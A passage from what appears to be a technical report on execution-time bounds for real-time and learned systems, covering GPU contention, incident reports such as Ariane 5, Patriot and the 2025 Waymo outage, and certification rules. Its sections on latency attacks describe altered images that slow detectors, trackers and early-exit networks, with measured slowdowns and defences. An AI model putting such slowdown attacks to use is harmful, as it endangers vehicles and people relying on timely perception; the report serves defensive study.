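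| Network and board | Deadline | Late with wrong memory speed | Late with correct memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, Orin NX | 4.8 ms | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| MobileNetV2, Orin Nano | 9 ms | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, Orin NX | 14 ms | 95.8% | 0.07% |
| YOLOv8s, Orin NX | 30 ms | 86.3% | 0% |

Regular running times make this kind of error more serious. If every run takes almost the same time and that time is slightly longer than the deadline, nearly every run is late. If the prediction instead comes from a slower memory clock, the system meets its deadlines but wastes energy.

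Late results also came in groups. After one late result, the probability that the next would also be late was as high as 0.74, compared with 0.001 if late results had been independent, and up to 16 occurred in a row. The racing-car controller that Xu and colleagues studied is proven safe only when no two consecutive results are late.

### Two networks on one graphics processor

A vehicle that runs several detectors may have to run them all on one graphics processor. Kang tested MobileNetV2 alongside a second vision network that ran ten times a second. The median running time hardly changed, but 10% to 14% of runs had to wait for the other network, and at least 2% missed a 7-millisecond deadline at every clock speed. The effect on a language model was larger. Its median time per *token*, a word or part of a word, rose only from 26.1 to 26.8 milliseconds, but 31% of tokens took 42 to 43 milliseconds,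 and 32% missed a 28-millisecond deadline.

Kang's remedy is to measure 200 runs while the other program is active and accept a deadline only if the longest run leaves enough time. For the language model, the first acceptable deadline was 44 milliseconds, and 0.11% of tokens missed it. The system has to measure again if a different program replaces the one that was active during the measurement.

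Another approach is to divide the graphics processor. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) compared three NVIDIA mechanisms for doing this in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. They first found the highest rate at which each network met every deadline in three batches of 1,000 runs, then added a second copy of the network and gradually increased its rate.

| Mechanism | What each program has to itself | Result |
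|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service | Nothing | Often fewer late results than without it, but no real isolation |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Compute units and memory | Almost no late results for a medium-sized network, some for a large one at high rates |
| Green Contexts | Compute units | Poor isolation on the Orin Nano, almost complete on the larger AGX Orin |

The Orin Nano did poorly because two busy networks brought the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the graphics processor's clock dropped to about half its maximum. The networks had separate compute units but shared a power supply. The AGX Orin has a higher power limit and did not slow down. Dividing the processor also reduces speed. With half of the Orin Nano's compute units, MobileNetV2 could process 79 images a second instead of 134.

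### Work that grows with the scene

Object detectors often propose several overlapping boxes for one object. A further step, *non-maximum suppression*, keeps the most confident box and discards those that overlap it. In the worst case it compares every pair, so 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 19,000 boxes need about 180 million.

Some newer detectors omit this step and always evaluate the same number of possible objects. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin with images altered to make them report more objects. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. However, the next program in the chain, a *tracker* that matches detections to objects in earlier images, took longer, which measurements of the detector alone would have missed. With one detector, the number of detections rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per image, and the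 median tracking time rose from 3.1 to 6.8 milliseconds.

Running time also depends on the input in other systems, even without tampering. *Audo-Sight* (2025) describes an assistant for blind people that detects objects in 189 milliseconds on average but may need several more seconds to recognise faces, depending on how many there are. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that the running time of systems with laser scanners can vary with traffic and weather, because both change the number of points to process.

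Crowded scenes are not always the slowest to process. In *FALCON*, the measured running time of one vision network did not correlate with the number of objects. The language model in *Audo-Sight* sometimes took 8 seconds, also with no visible link to the number of objects, but it slowed down when processing rare words. An engineer who tested only busy streets could miss these slow cases.

### Models that decide how much to compute

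A network with *early exits* checks its confidence after some of its layers and stops if the confidence is high enough. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems and of attempts to slow them down, describes a network split between a small device and a remote server, in which the device handles easy images alone. When researchers altered the images so that almost all of them went on to the server, the average time rose to about 11 milliseconds on both image collections. This was 22 times the normal average for one collection and 1.5 times for the other, which originally had fewer easy images. As with cascades of classifiers, such inputs invalidate an estimate based on average savings but not a deadline that allows time for the complete network.

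Language models produce their output one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. The same is true of *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes one for drones that runs on a Jetson AGX Orin. It takes 47.8 milliseconds to process the image and instruction, and produces a single action token after 50.7 milliseconds. A three-sentence description of the scene takes 165 milliseconds. The system therefore treats the action as the task with the deadline and generates descriptions less often, in the background.

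Other models produce actions in a fixed number of steps. A ten-step model in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) took 61.6 ± 6.2 milliseconds over 620 runs. The camera added about 50 milliseconds before the model could start, and the robot took another 15 to respond to a command, so the model accounted for about half of the total delay. Running time also depends on how far ahead a model plans, which the designer can choose. In *Unifying Perception and Action* (2025), extending the prediction from 12 to 48 frames raised one model's time from 168 to 244 milliseconds and another's from 61 to 71.

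Even for the same model, the spread in running time depends on the hardware. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) gives the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles on two small computers. OpenVLA-OFT took 243 to 360 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Thor and 492 to 498 milliseconds on a computer with an AMD Ryzen processor. The Ryzen machine was slower, but its running times varied much less. These figures leave out the slowest 5% of runs, which matter most for a deadline.

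The length of the output also affects the time per token. A language model computes each token using everything it has written so far, and in Kang's tests the time per token rose by up to 2.7% over 2,000 tokens. With a deadline of 27 milliseconds, this raised the share of late tokens from 0.83% in the first 500 to 9.9% in the last 500. Kang's method therefore also limits the length of an answer, to about 2,140 tokens for a deadline of 28 milliseconds.

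Gu and colleagues stress in their survey that only a limit enforced by the running program guarantees a maximum output length. An instruction to answer briefly may shorten most outputs, but the model may not follow it. Enforced limits are often generous. In one study of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. Lowering the limit reduces the longest possible running time, but it may cut off a long, correct answer before the useful part.

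### Deliberately induced delay

An attacker may want a correct answer to arrive too late. In *Overload* (2023), an object detector on a Jetson NX normally took 16.4 milliseconds, and specially altered images increased this 13-fold on average by producing thousands of false detections. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a later attack, SlowTrack, that slowed tracking by a factor of 454 but the whole vision system by a factor of 28. The difference follows from the share of time that tracking normally takes:

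total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Here f is the affected step's normal share of the running time and A is the factor by which that step slows down. With f = 0.06 and A = 454, the total running time is about 28 times normal. The same formula also gives the slowdown a system can tolerate. If a system normally takes 30 milliseconds and has a deadline of 50, a step that takes up 10% of the time can slow down 7.7-fold before the system misses its deadline, while a step that takes up half the time can slow down only 2.3-fold.

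In the *TrackFlood* experiments, the outcome depended on the strength of the attack and on the rest of the system. The table gives results for the detector YOLOv10 with three trackers and a deadline of 33 milliseconds. The weak attack changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the strong one by at most 32.

| Tracker | Weak attack: slowdown | Weak attack: late images | Strong attack: slowdown | Strong attack: late images |
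|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| BOT-SORT | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |

BOT-SORT slowed down the least but was the only tracker with late images under the weak attack. It includes a slow step whose running time does not depend on the number of detections, so it was already close to the deadline.

These attacks are harder to carry out on a real vehicle than in the experiments, where the researchers changed the images digitally and knew exactly which model they were attacking. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, re-examined four attacks on non-maximum suppression and found that they did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector. They also concluded that, if this step runs on a GPU, the detector cannot produce enough boxes to exceed a limit of 100 milliseconds. On a CPU, one older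 detector could still reach 2 seconds.

An attacker can also slow a system down by overloading a resource it shares with others. In one experiment in the survey, small devices sent images to a shared server whenever their own network gave a low-confidence result. Altered images raised the share of images sent from 46% to almost 100%, roughly doubling the server's work. Because the server was already near capacity, the 99th percentile of other users' waiting times grew by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on when requests arrived. Limiting requests from unknown users cut this percentile from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then refused 52% of these users' legitimate requests, up from 2.8%.

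### Why rarity gives no protection against an attacker

An estimate that one run in a million exceeds its time limit reflects how often slow inputs occur in ordinary driving. An attacker who knows such an input can present it in every image, and the rate then depends on how often the attack succeeds. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, one alteration prepared in advance for each detector slowed tracking on 593 images that were not used to prepare it.

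Limits on consecutive failures are no safer if they come from recordings of normal operation. If an attacker could trigger the extra starts in the running-gear system, all 163 results could be late instead of at most 7. An attacker can also look for an input that slows both the main program and its fallback, so the engineer cannot multiply their separate failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

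An engineer can still argue that an attack is unlikely, for example because nobody outside the company can alter the camera images. This argument needs evidence about attackers' access, knowledge and motive, which millions of kilometres of driving without a slow run do not provide.

### Limiting the work instead of detecting the attack

A detector of suspicious inputs can miss an attack or mistake a crowded street for one. A fixed limit on the amount of work avoids this problem if it applies before the expensive step. Monteuuis and colleagues reduced the number of boxes that non-maximum suppression could report from 300 to 10. This protects the tracker from a sudden increase in detections, but non-maximum suppression has already compared all the candidates by the time the limit applies, so its own running time may not change.

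*TrackShield* (2026) places its limits inside the tracker, before the tracker matches detections to known objects. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the SlowTrack attack raised tracking time on a Jetson AGX Orin from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The limits alone reduced it to 12.6, and removing probable false objects reduced it to 6.3. With the full defence, the share of images that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. The defence did not restore the tracker's accuracy, and its results were still often wrong.

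The guarantee covers only the matching step. In a test with another tracker, a program that compares the appearance of objects ran before the limits applied and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. Limits on individual steps therefore do not guarantee a limit for the whole system.

A strict limit can also discard real objects. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues allowed only ten detections per image to reach the tracker. For one detector, this reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1% but let through only 42% of the detections in unaltered images. If a discarded detection was a pedestrian, the limit saved time but made the result less valuable.

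### What the longest measured run can show

A single slow run proves that a pathological execution exists, and a controlled comparison can identify its cause, as the tests by Sinha and colleagues did. Neither rules out a slower run, even if the researchers searched for one. With the detector YOLO26 and ByteTrack, doubling the permitted change to the images raised the slowdown only from 3.08 to 3.10, but this plateau may reflect the method of attack more than a limit of the system. YOLO26 reported 98 objects per image at that point, while YOLOv10, which evaluates the same number of possible objects, reported 238 under the same conditions.

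Establishing an upper limit requires an argument about the program, such as the one Takano built for the scan matcher by capping the number of comparisons. For a learned component, the engineer would have to cap the work in every step, including the tracker and the length of any text, and then prove how long each unit of work can take. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that this proof is especially difficult on graphics processors, where caches, competing programs and changing clock speeds all affect the running time.

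## Industry surveys and incident reports

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers, who choose their own systems and test conditions. A survey of engineers shows how they set time limits for real products. Reports on accidents and breakdowns show what happened when a condition that engineers had left out occurred in service.

### How practitioners estimate execution times

Akesson, Nasri and colleagues (2021), in *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems*, asked 32 questions of people who develop real-time systems for aircraft, cars, consumer electronics and other products. Between December 2019 and April 2020, 120 people started the questionnaire and 97 finished it. Each described one system they knew well, and three quarters of these systems had a safety-critical part. The table omits respondents who answered "I do not know".

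| Answer | Respondents | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure execution times | 66 of 87 | 76% | 66–85% |
| Use static analysis | 33 of 87 | 38% | 27–49% |
| Do both | 23 of 87 | 26% | 17–36% |
| Run tests and check for overruns | 59 of 84 | 70% | 60–80% |
| Most time-critical functions may miss some deadlines | 44 of 66 | 67% | 54–79% |
| They may miss more than one deadline in 100 | 20 of 66 | 30% | 19–40% |
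| The system tolerates two or more misses in a row | 24 of 57 | 42% | 29–55% |

Measurement is twice as common as static analysis. Of the 87 respondents, 23 do both and 43, about half, measure without any static analysis, so this second group generally works with nominal execution times. Their hardware makes proofs difficult in any case, since 81% of the systems contained multicore processors.

The confidence intervals account for chance but not for how the researchers recruited respondents. They invited 114 of their industry contacts, encouraged them to pass the invitation on, and asked 20 academics to do the same. More than 80% of respondents had some link with real-time research, and about two thirds worked for companies with over 1,000 employees. Akesson and colleagues therefore generalise their results only to practitioners with direct or second-hand links to academic researchers. Static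 analysis may be even less common elsewhere in industry.

The overall figures also hide differences between industries. In avionics, 87% of respondents considered predictable timing very important, compared with 48% in the car industry and 26% in consumer electronics. None of the questions concerned learned components.

Akesson and colleagues then tested whether experts already knew these results. They wrote a quiz of 13 questions with three answers each, so guessing would average 33%. Academic researchers scored 27% and practitioners 35%. An engineer who defends an exclusion as common practice may therefore be wrong about how common it is.

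### How many late results a system tolerates

Two thirds of those who gave a definite answer said that even their most time-critical functions could miss some deadlines without causing a system failure. However, 35% of respondents did not know how often these functions could miss deadlines, and 40% did not know how many misses in a row the system could tolerate. If no system in the "do not know" group tolerated misses, the share of systems that did would fall from 67% to 45%.

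Engineers who do not know a system's tolerance for late results cannot tell whether an error model's limit on them is acceptable. The questionnaire also did not ask how respondents arrived at their answers. Some may have relied on experience, which can mislead if past missed deadlines happened to occur at harmless moments.

Most of the systems react to a missed deadline. 45% of respondents said the system reports the miss and continues, 30% said it restarts tasks, and 30% said it reboots (they could choose several answers). Rebooting was more common in systems with a safety-critical part (36%) than in others (8%). Only 7% said that misses never happen, although 15% had said that they must not. Rebooting is safe only if the system can do without its computer during the restart, which depends on what the system is doing at the time.

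### A limit that held on the previous rocket

Incident reports can show that a certain kind of reasoning can fail, and how, but not how often exclusions fail, because investigators write reports only about exclusions that failed. It also matters whether the failure was one of timing (a result arrives late), value (a result arrives on time but is wrong) or load (the system handles each request correctly but receives too many at once).

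On its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to two identical computers, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software converted some numbers into integers, a format with a smaller range, and one number was too large for that format, which caused an error.

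The designers had found seven variables that could cause this error but protected only four. People involved in the project told the Board that they could not protect every conversion because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80%. The designers considered the other three variables safe because they were "physically limited" or had a large margin. They had accepted a risk of incorrect results to save processor time.

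For the variable that failed, this reasoning was correct on Ariane 4, which used practically the same software. The variable depended on horizontal velocity, which on Ariane 4 stayed well within the limit for the about 40 seconds that the program ran after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the computers' specification, so the tests did not include it. The Board also found nothing in the source code to justify leaving the variable unprotected, which made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to notice.

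The software detected the error at once and, as specified, shut the computer down. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other computer can take over, but a second computer adds no protection against a fault in software that both run. The standby computer had encountered the same error 0.05 seconds earlier and had already shut down. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

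Ariane 5 did not need the program that failed. The program aligned the measuring system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, which happened once, in 1989. According to the Inquiry Board, engineers kept this feature on Ariane 5 presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

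The Board recommended switching off the alignment program after lift-off, testing with realistic trajectories, and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also recommends reviewing all implicit assumptions about the values that equipment supplies. The reasoning about the other two unprotected variables may have been correct, but the 40-second flight was too short to test it properly.

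### A system that ran longer than expected

Operating conditions can also change because people use the same equipment differently. In 1991 the US Army used its Patriot air-defence system against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, the designers had expected the system to defend against aircraft in Europe and to operate for only a few hours in one place.

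The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into seconds using 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the calculated time fell about 95 billionths of a second further behind with each count. The table shows how this error shifted the area the radar searched for the missile.

| Hours since start | Error in calculated time | Shift of the search area |
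|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

On 11 February 1991, the office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after 8 hours of operation. Army officials considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed other users did not run the system for that long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times", but did not specify how long that was.

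The Army could have calculated from the Israeli data how long a Patriot battery could run before it lost the ability to track a Scud. The shift in the radar's range gate grows in proportion to running time, so the 20% shift seen after 8 hours would reach 50% after 20 hours, when tracking fails. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software arrived the next day. Until then, restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept the error small.

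The computer delivered its predictions on time, but they were wrong, and nothing alerted the crew. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against external recorders, fearing they might shut the system down. Tests under the expected conditions would have given little warning either, because the shift would never have exceeded 14 metres, even in a thousand two-hour tests.

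The probability of failure therefore depended almost entirely on how people used the system. With the old software, any battery that ran for 100 hours would have looked for a Scud in the wrong place. The officials excluded this case based on a guess about users' habits, which they could have checked by asking crews how long their batteries had been running. After the war, the Army carried out an endurance test to find out whether long running times caused other problems.

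### A missed deadline on Mars

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, which landed in 1997, had a failure of timing. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, gives a first-hand account as the leader of its software team. Every 125 milliseconds, a setup task prepared the data traffic between the computer and its instruments. A distribution task had to pass on the results of the previous round before the setup task started again. A much less urgent task handled weather data. The deadline miss arose as follows:

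1. The weather task locked a data structure that the distribution task also needed.
2. Tasks of medium priority interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task started and had to wait for the lock.
4. More medium-priority work kept the weather task from running, so the lock stayed closed.
5. The setup task started, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

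Engineers call this *priority inversion*, because less urgent tasks hold up a more urgent one. Reeves's team had protected other locks against it but overlooked this one, which was inside the commercial operating system.

However, the team knowingly postponed work on the fault. They had seen it before landing but could not reproduce it, and they gave it a lower priority than the landing software. They accepted the risk because they knew the spacecraft would recover by resetting itself. On Mars, data arrived faster than expected and there was more scientific work, so the medium-priority tasks were busier than in any test before launch.

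The reset preserved the data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. On Earth, the team reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours with a recording tool it had deliberately left in the software. It then switched on *priority inheritance*, which temporarily gives a task that holds a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. The supplier had left this option off to make the operating system faster. The change affected every lock of the same type, so the team first used analysis and testing to check that it would not cause problems elsewhere.

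Reeves concludes, "We had our priorities right." He is judging his own team's decision, but the outcome supports him. The team had relied on a tested fallback rather than on the fault being rare. Its tests included several resets in a row during the descent through the atmosphere. On Ariane 5, by contrast, shutting down the computer was fatal because the measuring system could not work out the rocket's orientation again in flight.

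### Hundreds of cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote operator before crossing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the operator advises the car but does not take control of it.

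Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. But the cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some blocked traffic while they waited. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives said that the cars handled the early stages well but that requests increased as the power cut continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area and made 1,593 stops there. City officials said that each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

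Waymo had about 70 remote assistants but, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, declined to disclose the ratio of operators to cars. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, and each operator needs 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks once an hour, for a total of about 13 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, the probability of more than 40 requests in a given minute is about one in a billion.

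In a power cut, each car might send a request after every 4 minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 40 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 160 cars moving. The other 640 stand still, each waiting 16 minutes for an answer. The one-in-a-billion estimate no longer applies because the requests have a common cause.

This could happen without any car making a wrong decision. Operators spent no longer than usual on each request, but response times grew because requests waited longer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the disruption an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

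The cars' fallback of stopping and waiting also worked less well for a fleet than for a single car. One stopped car is a minor obstacle, but many can block each other and everyone else. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be difficult to resolve if the company treats each vehicle as independent. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At least 63 cars had to wait for someone to retrieve them. The emergency hotline was overloaded, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

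These figures are an incomplete measure of the harm. San Francisco acknowledged in a filing to the state regulator that its records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of the effects on emergency response.

Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It does not mention any decision to rule out a larger one. The exclusion was therefore implicit. Waymo kept using the procedure as its fleet grew, until a much larger power cut overloaded it.

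After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests for help reduce the load, but they also mean fewer human checks on the cars' decisions. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that the cars can do without these checks. Even if all of them had been safe, independent and unaided, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300, by the same calculation used for test runs without an exceedance.

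### New problems in 2026

Waymo's cars contributed to another traffic jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie mentions reports that the manual overrides for emergency services "did not work as designed". If so, another fallback failed when the city needed it. Waymo's response in the article does not explain the cause, so it is unclear whether engineers had excluded anything relevant.

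Another series of incidents involved freeway construction zones. In May 2026, a passenger wrote that a Waymo car had driven through traffic cones and sped away from the police. Waymo recalled its software and updated it to better handle construction and emergency closures. On 30 July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

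*Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reported that California ordered Waymo off its freeways less than four months later. The order followed further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then suspended freeway driving throughout the United States, having offered it in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Fixing the known failures had not been enough to make construction zones safe for the cars, either because the update did not cover the situations they encountered in the autumn or because those situations had a different cause.

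## Certification rules and the safety argument for an exclusion

The reason for an exclusion is easily lost. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variable unprotected, and Waymo mentions no decision to rule out a large power cut. Certification rules require developers to record and defend such reasons. For timing, most rules require evidence about the longest running time but don't specify how strong it must be, so the developer's supporting argument matters a lot.

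### Timing rules for aircraft software

Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, or its European equivalent, ED-12C. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, still presents ED-12C as the European standard for airborne software in its course description *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, updated in October 2026.

Graydon and Bate (2013), in *Realistic Safety Cases for the Timing of Systems*, identify two timing requirements in DO-178B and its successor. Developers must review and analyse the source code to determine its worst-case execution time, and they must test the software on its hardware in a way that could reveal missed time limits. Official clarifications allow static analysis, but they allow measurement only if the developer can show that the tests include the worst case. Graydon and Bate found no guidance on how to show this. Their conversations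 with practitioners, assessors and tool vendors suggested that measurement might nevertheless be the more common method.

These rules do not specify whether a developer may use a probabilistic WCET. In their work on mixed-criticality scheduling, Graydon and Bate explain that developers and assessors agree in advance on the activities that will satisfy the standard. A developer who wants to rely on an exceedance probability would first need the assessor to agree to it.

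For processors with several active cores, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued further guidance. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) applies if any software on the chip, or the hardware itself, is at level A, B or C. The applicant has to find the chip's *interference channels*, through which a program on one core can slow down a program on another, and verify the countermeasures. The next step depends on the platform:

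- If no program can use more than its share of time and resources, whatever the other cores are doing, the applicant may determine each program's WCET separately.
- Otherwise, the applicant has to mitigate the interference for a program, or determine its WCET by analysis and confirm it by testing on the real chip with all the software running.

EASA considers simulation less likely to find errors than tests on the chip, because manufacturers do not disclose the chip's internal mechanisms. EASA's guidance does not provide for a time limit with a stated probability of being exceeded. The guidance is not mandatory, so an applicant could propose such a limit as an alternative, but EASA would have to approve it. The US counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), is not legally binding either.

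The guidance does not apply to interactions with cores that serve only as graphics processors under the control of another core, an exception that matters for learned components. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, a stall in this kind of arrangement increased a network's running time from 0.8 to 98 milliseconds. An applicant who follows the guidance could therefore miss one of the largest delays researchers have measured. The applicant does have to declare energy-saving features that change clock speeds. Kang found that such features can make almost every result late.

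### Timing rules for road vehicles

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to address hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Graydon and Bate examined the 2011 edition, which requires developers to estimate an upper limit on execution time when they design the software, and later to test whether each task is allotted enough time. It recommends monitoring execution time while the system runs, but does not specify how to test or what to do if the estimate is weak. The 2018 second edition still requires this estimate and does not prescribe a method for obtaining it. A carmaker can therefore use statistics to support the estimate, but has to justify treating the result as an upper limit.

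A car can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned, for instance when its camera works as designed but its neural network does not recognise a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. Developers search for situations in which the function is unsafe, improve it, and argue that the risk from situations they have not found is low enough. They can set statistical targets, such as a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour per hour of driving. Developers can thus use probabilities to argue that a learned component's outputs are safe enough, but a low rate of dangerous behaviour in test drives does not establish an upper limit on the component's running time.

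ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards and covers AI in road vehicles. It is a preliminary document that ISO must review within three years. It focuses on errors in AI components and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, so developers still need ISO 26262 for software and chip timing.

### Unfinished rules for learned components in aircraft

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

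EASA's technical guidance goes further than the proposed regulations. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations in which the human user may be absent.

The industry's own standard, which engineers in Europe and the United States are writing jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from August 2025, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft in December 2026, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

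This work has not focused on timing. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, sets aside questions about how developers turn a model into running software, including the predictability of end-to-end response times. Until the new rules are final, a developer has to defend the running time of a learned component under the existing rules for software and multicore processors. No adopted rule specific to machine learning allows a probability in place of a bound.

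### Connecting the time limit to the reaction

A developer can meet all these requirements and still have a weak argument. Graydon and Bate illustrate this with a safety case for an engine controller from the 1990s, whose logic they consider typical of later practice. The safety case includes an argument that the controller meets its deadlines because its scheduler is predictable and a timing analysis shows that every task finishes in time. It also includes an argument that a *watchdog*, a hardware timer that restarts the processor if the software stops responding, will deal with any overrun, but nothing connects the two arguments.

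The right reaction to a missed deadline depends on how good the timing analysis is. If the analysis shows convincingly that the software cannot overrun, a missed deadline points to a hardware fault, and restarting the processor is reasonable. If the time limit is only the longest time seen in a small set of tests, we should expect some overruns even when the hardware is healthy. A restart then turns a result that is a few milliseconds late into a much longer interruption.

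Graydon and Bate propose a different structure and apply it to anti-lock brakes. The software should react within 50 milliseconds of a wheel locking. Because they could not show this with enough confidence, they added a second requirement, which the system has to meet with greater confidence. It has to react within 200 milliseconds, even if it first has to detect a stuck task and restart it. If a restart does not help, the system resets the processor or switches itself off and turns on a warning light. The driver can still brake, because the brakes are mainly hydraulic.

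This structure suits an exclusion well because the typical-case bound supports the 50-millisecond requirement, and the 200-millisecond requirement covers the executions that the bound leaves out. But restarting a task helps only if the cause of the delay was temporary. A detector that ran too long because the street was crowded will receive an almost identical image after the restart and may run too long again.

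Graydon and Bate also list ways in which an execution-time limit can be wrong. The engineer may have analysed an outdated version of the program, the tool may contain an error, someone may have entered the wrong limit for a loop, or the tests may have missed a slow path. Additional evidence helps only if it is not affected by the same mistake. For example, end-to-end tests add little confidence if they use the same test cases as the timing analysis.

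### The claims behind an exclusion

An engineer who leaves pathological executions out of an analysis has to support seven claims:

1. The worst-case bounds hold under stated conditions.
2. Every choice based on typical behaviour leaves a safe way to finish.
3. The system detects departures from typical behaviour in time.
4. The fallback has reserved resources and its own worst-case bound.
5. The system can tolerate the number of departures and the way they cluster.
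6. The argument covers common causes and attackers.
7. Engineers re-examine the exclusion when the model, the hardware or the surroundings change.

A hypothetical driverless shuttle travels at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Every 100 milliseconds it takes a picture of the road and checks it with the fast, medium and slow detectors from the earlier example. If one time unit is 10 milliseconds, a typical check takes 50 milliseconds and the longest takes 60. The result is due 100 milliseconds after the picture. A result of "clear" means the shuttle may use the 20 metres that lay ahead of it when it took the picture.

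A separate small processor controls the brakes and starts braking if the next "clear" does not arrive on time. In the worst case, the detectors stop working just after delivering a result. The table follows the shuttle from the last picture found to be clear.

| Step | Longest time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Until the next picture's result is due | 200 ms | 2.0 m |
| Timer detects that the result is missing | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
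| Brake controller takes over | 20 ms | 0.2 m |
| Brakes build up full force | 200 ms | 2.0 m |
| Shuttle brakes at 4 m/s² | 2,500 ms | 12.5 m |
| Total | 2,930 ms | 16.8 m |

The shuttle stops with 3.2 metres to spare. The calculation has to compare distances because comparing times would wrongly suggest an overrun. At constant speed, the shuttle would reach the end of the cleared stretch in 2 seconds, but it can take almost 3 seconds to stop and still stay within that stretch because it slows down on the way.

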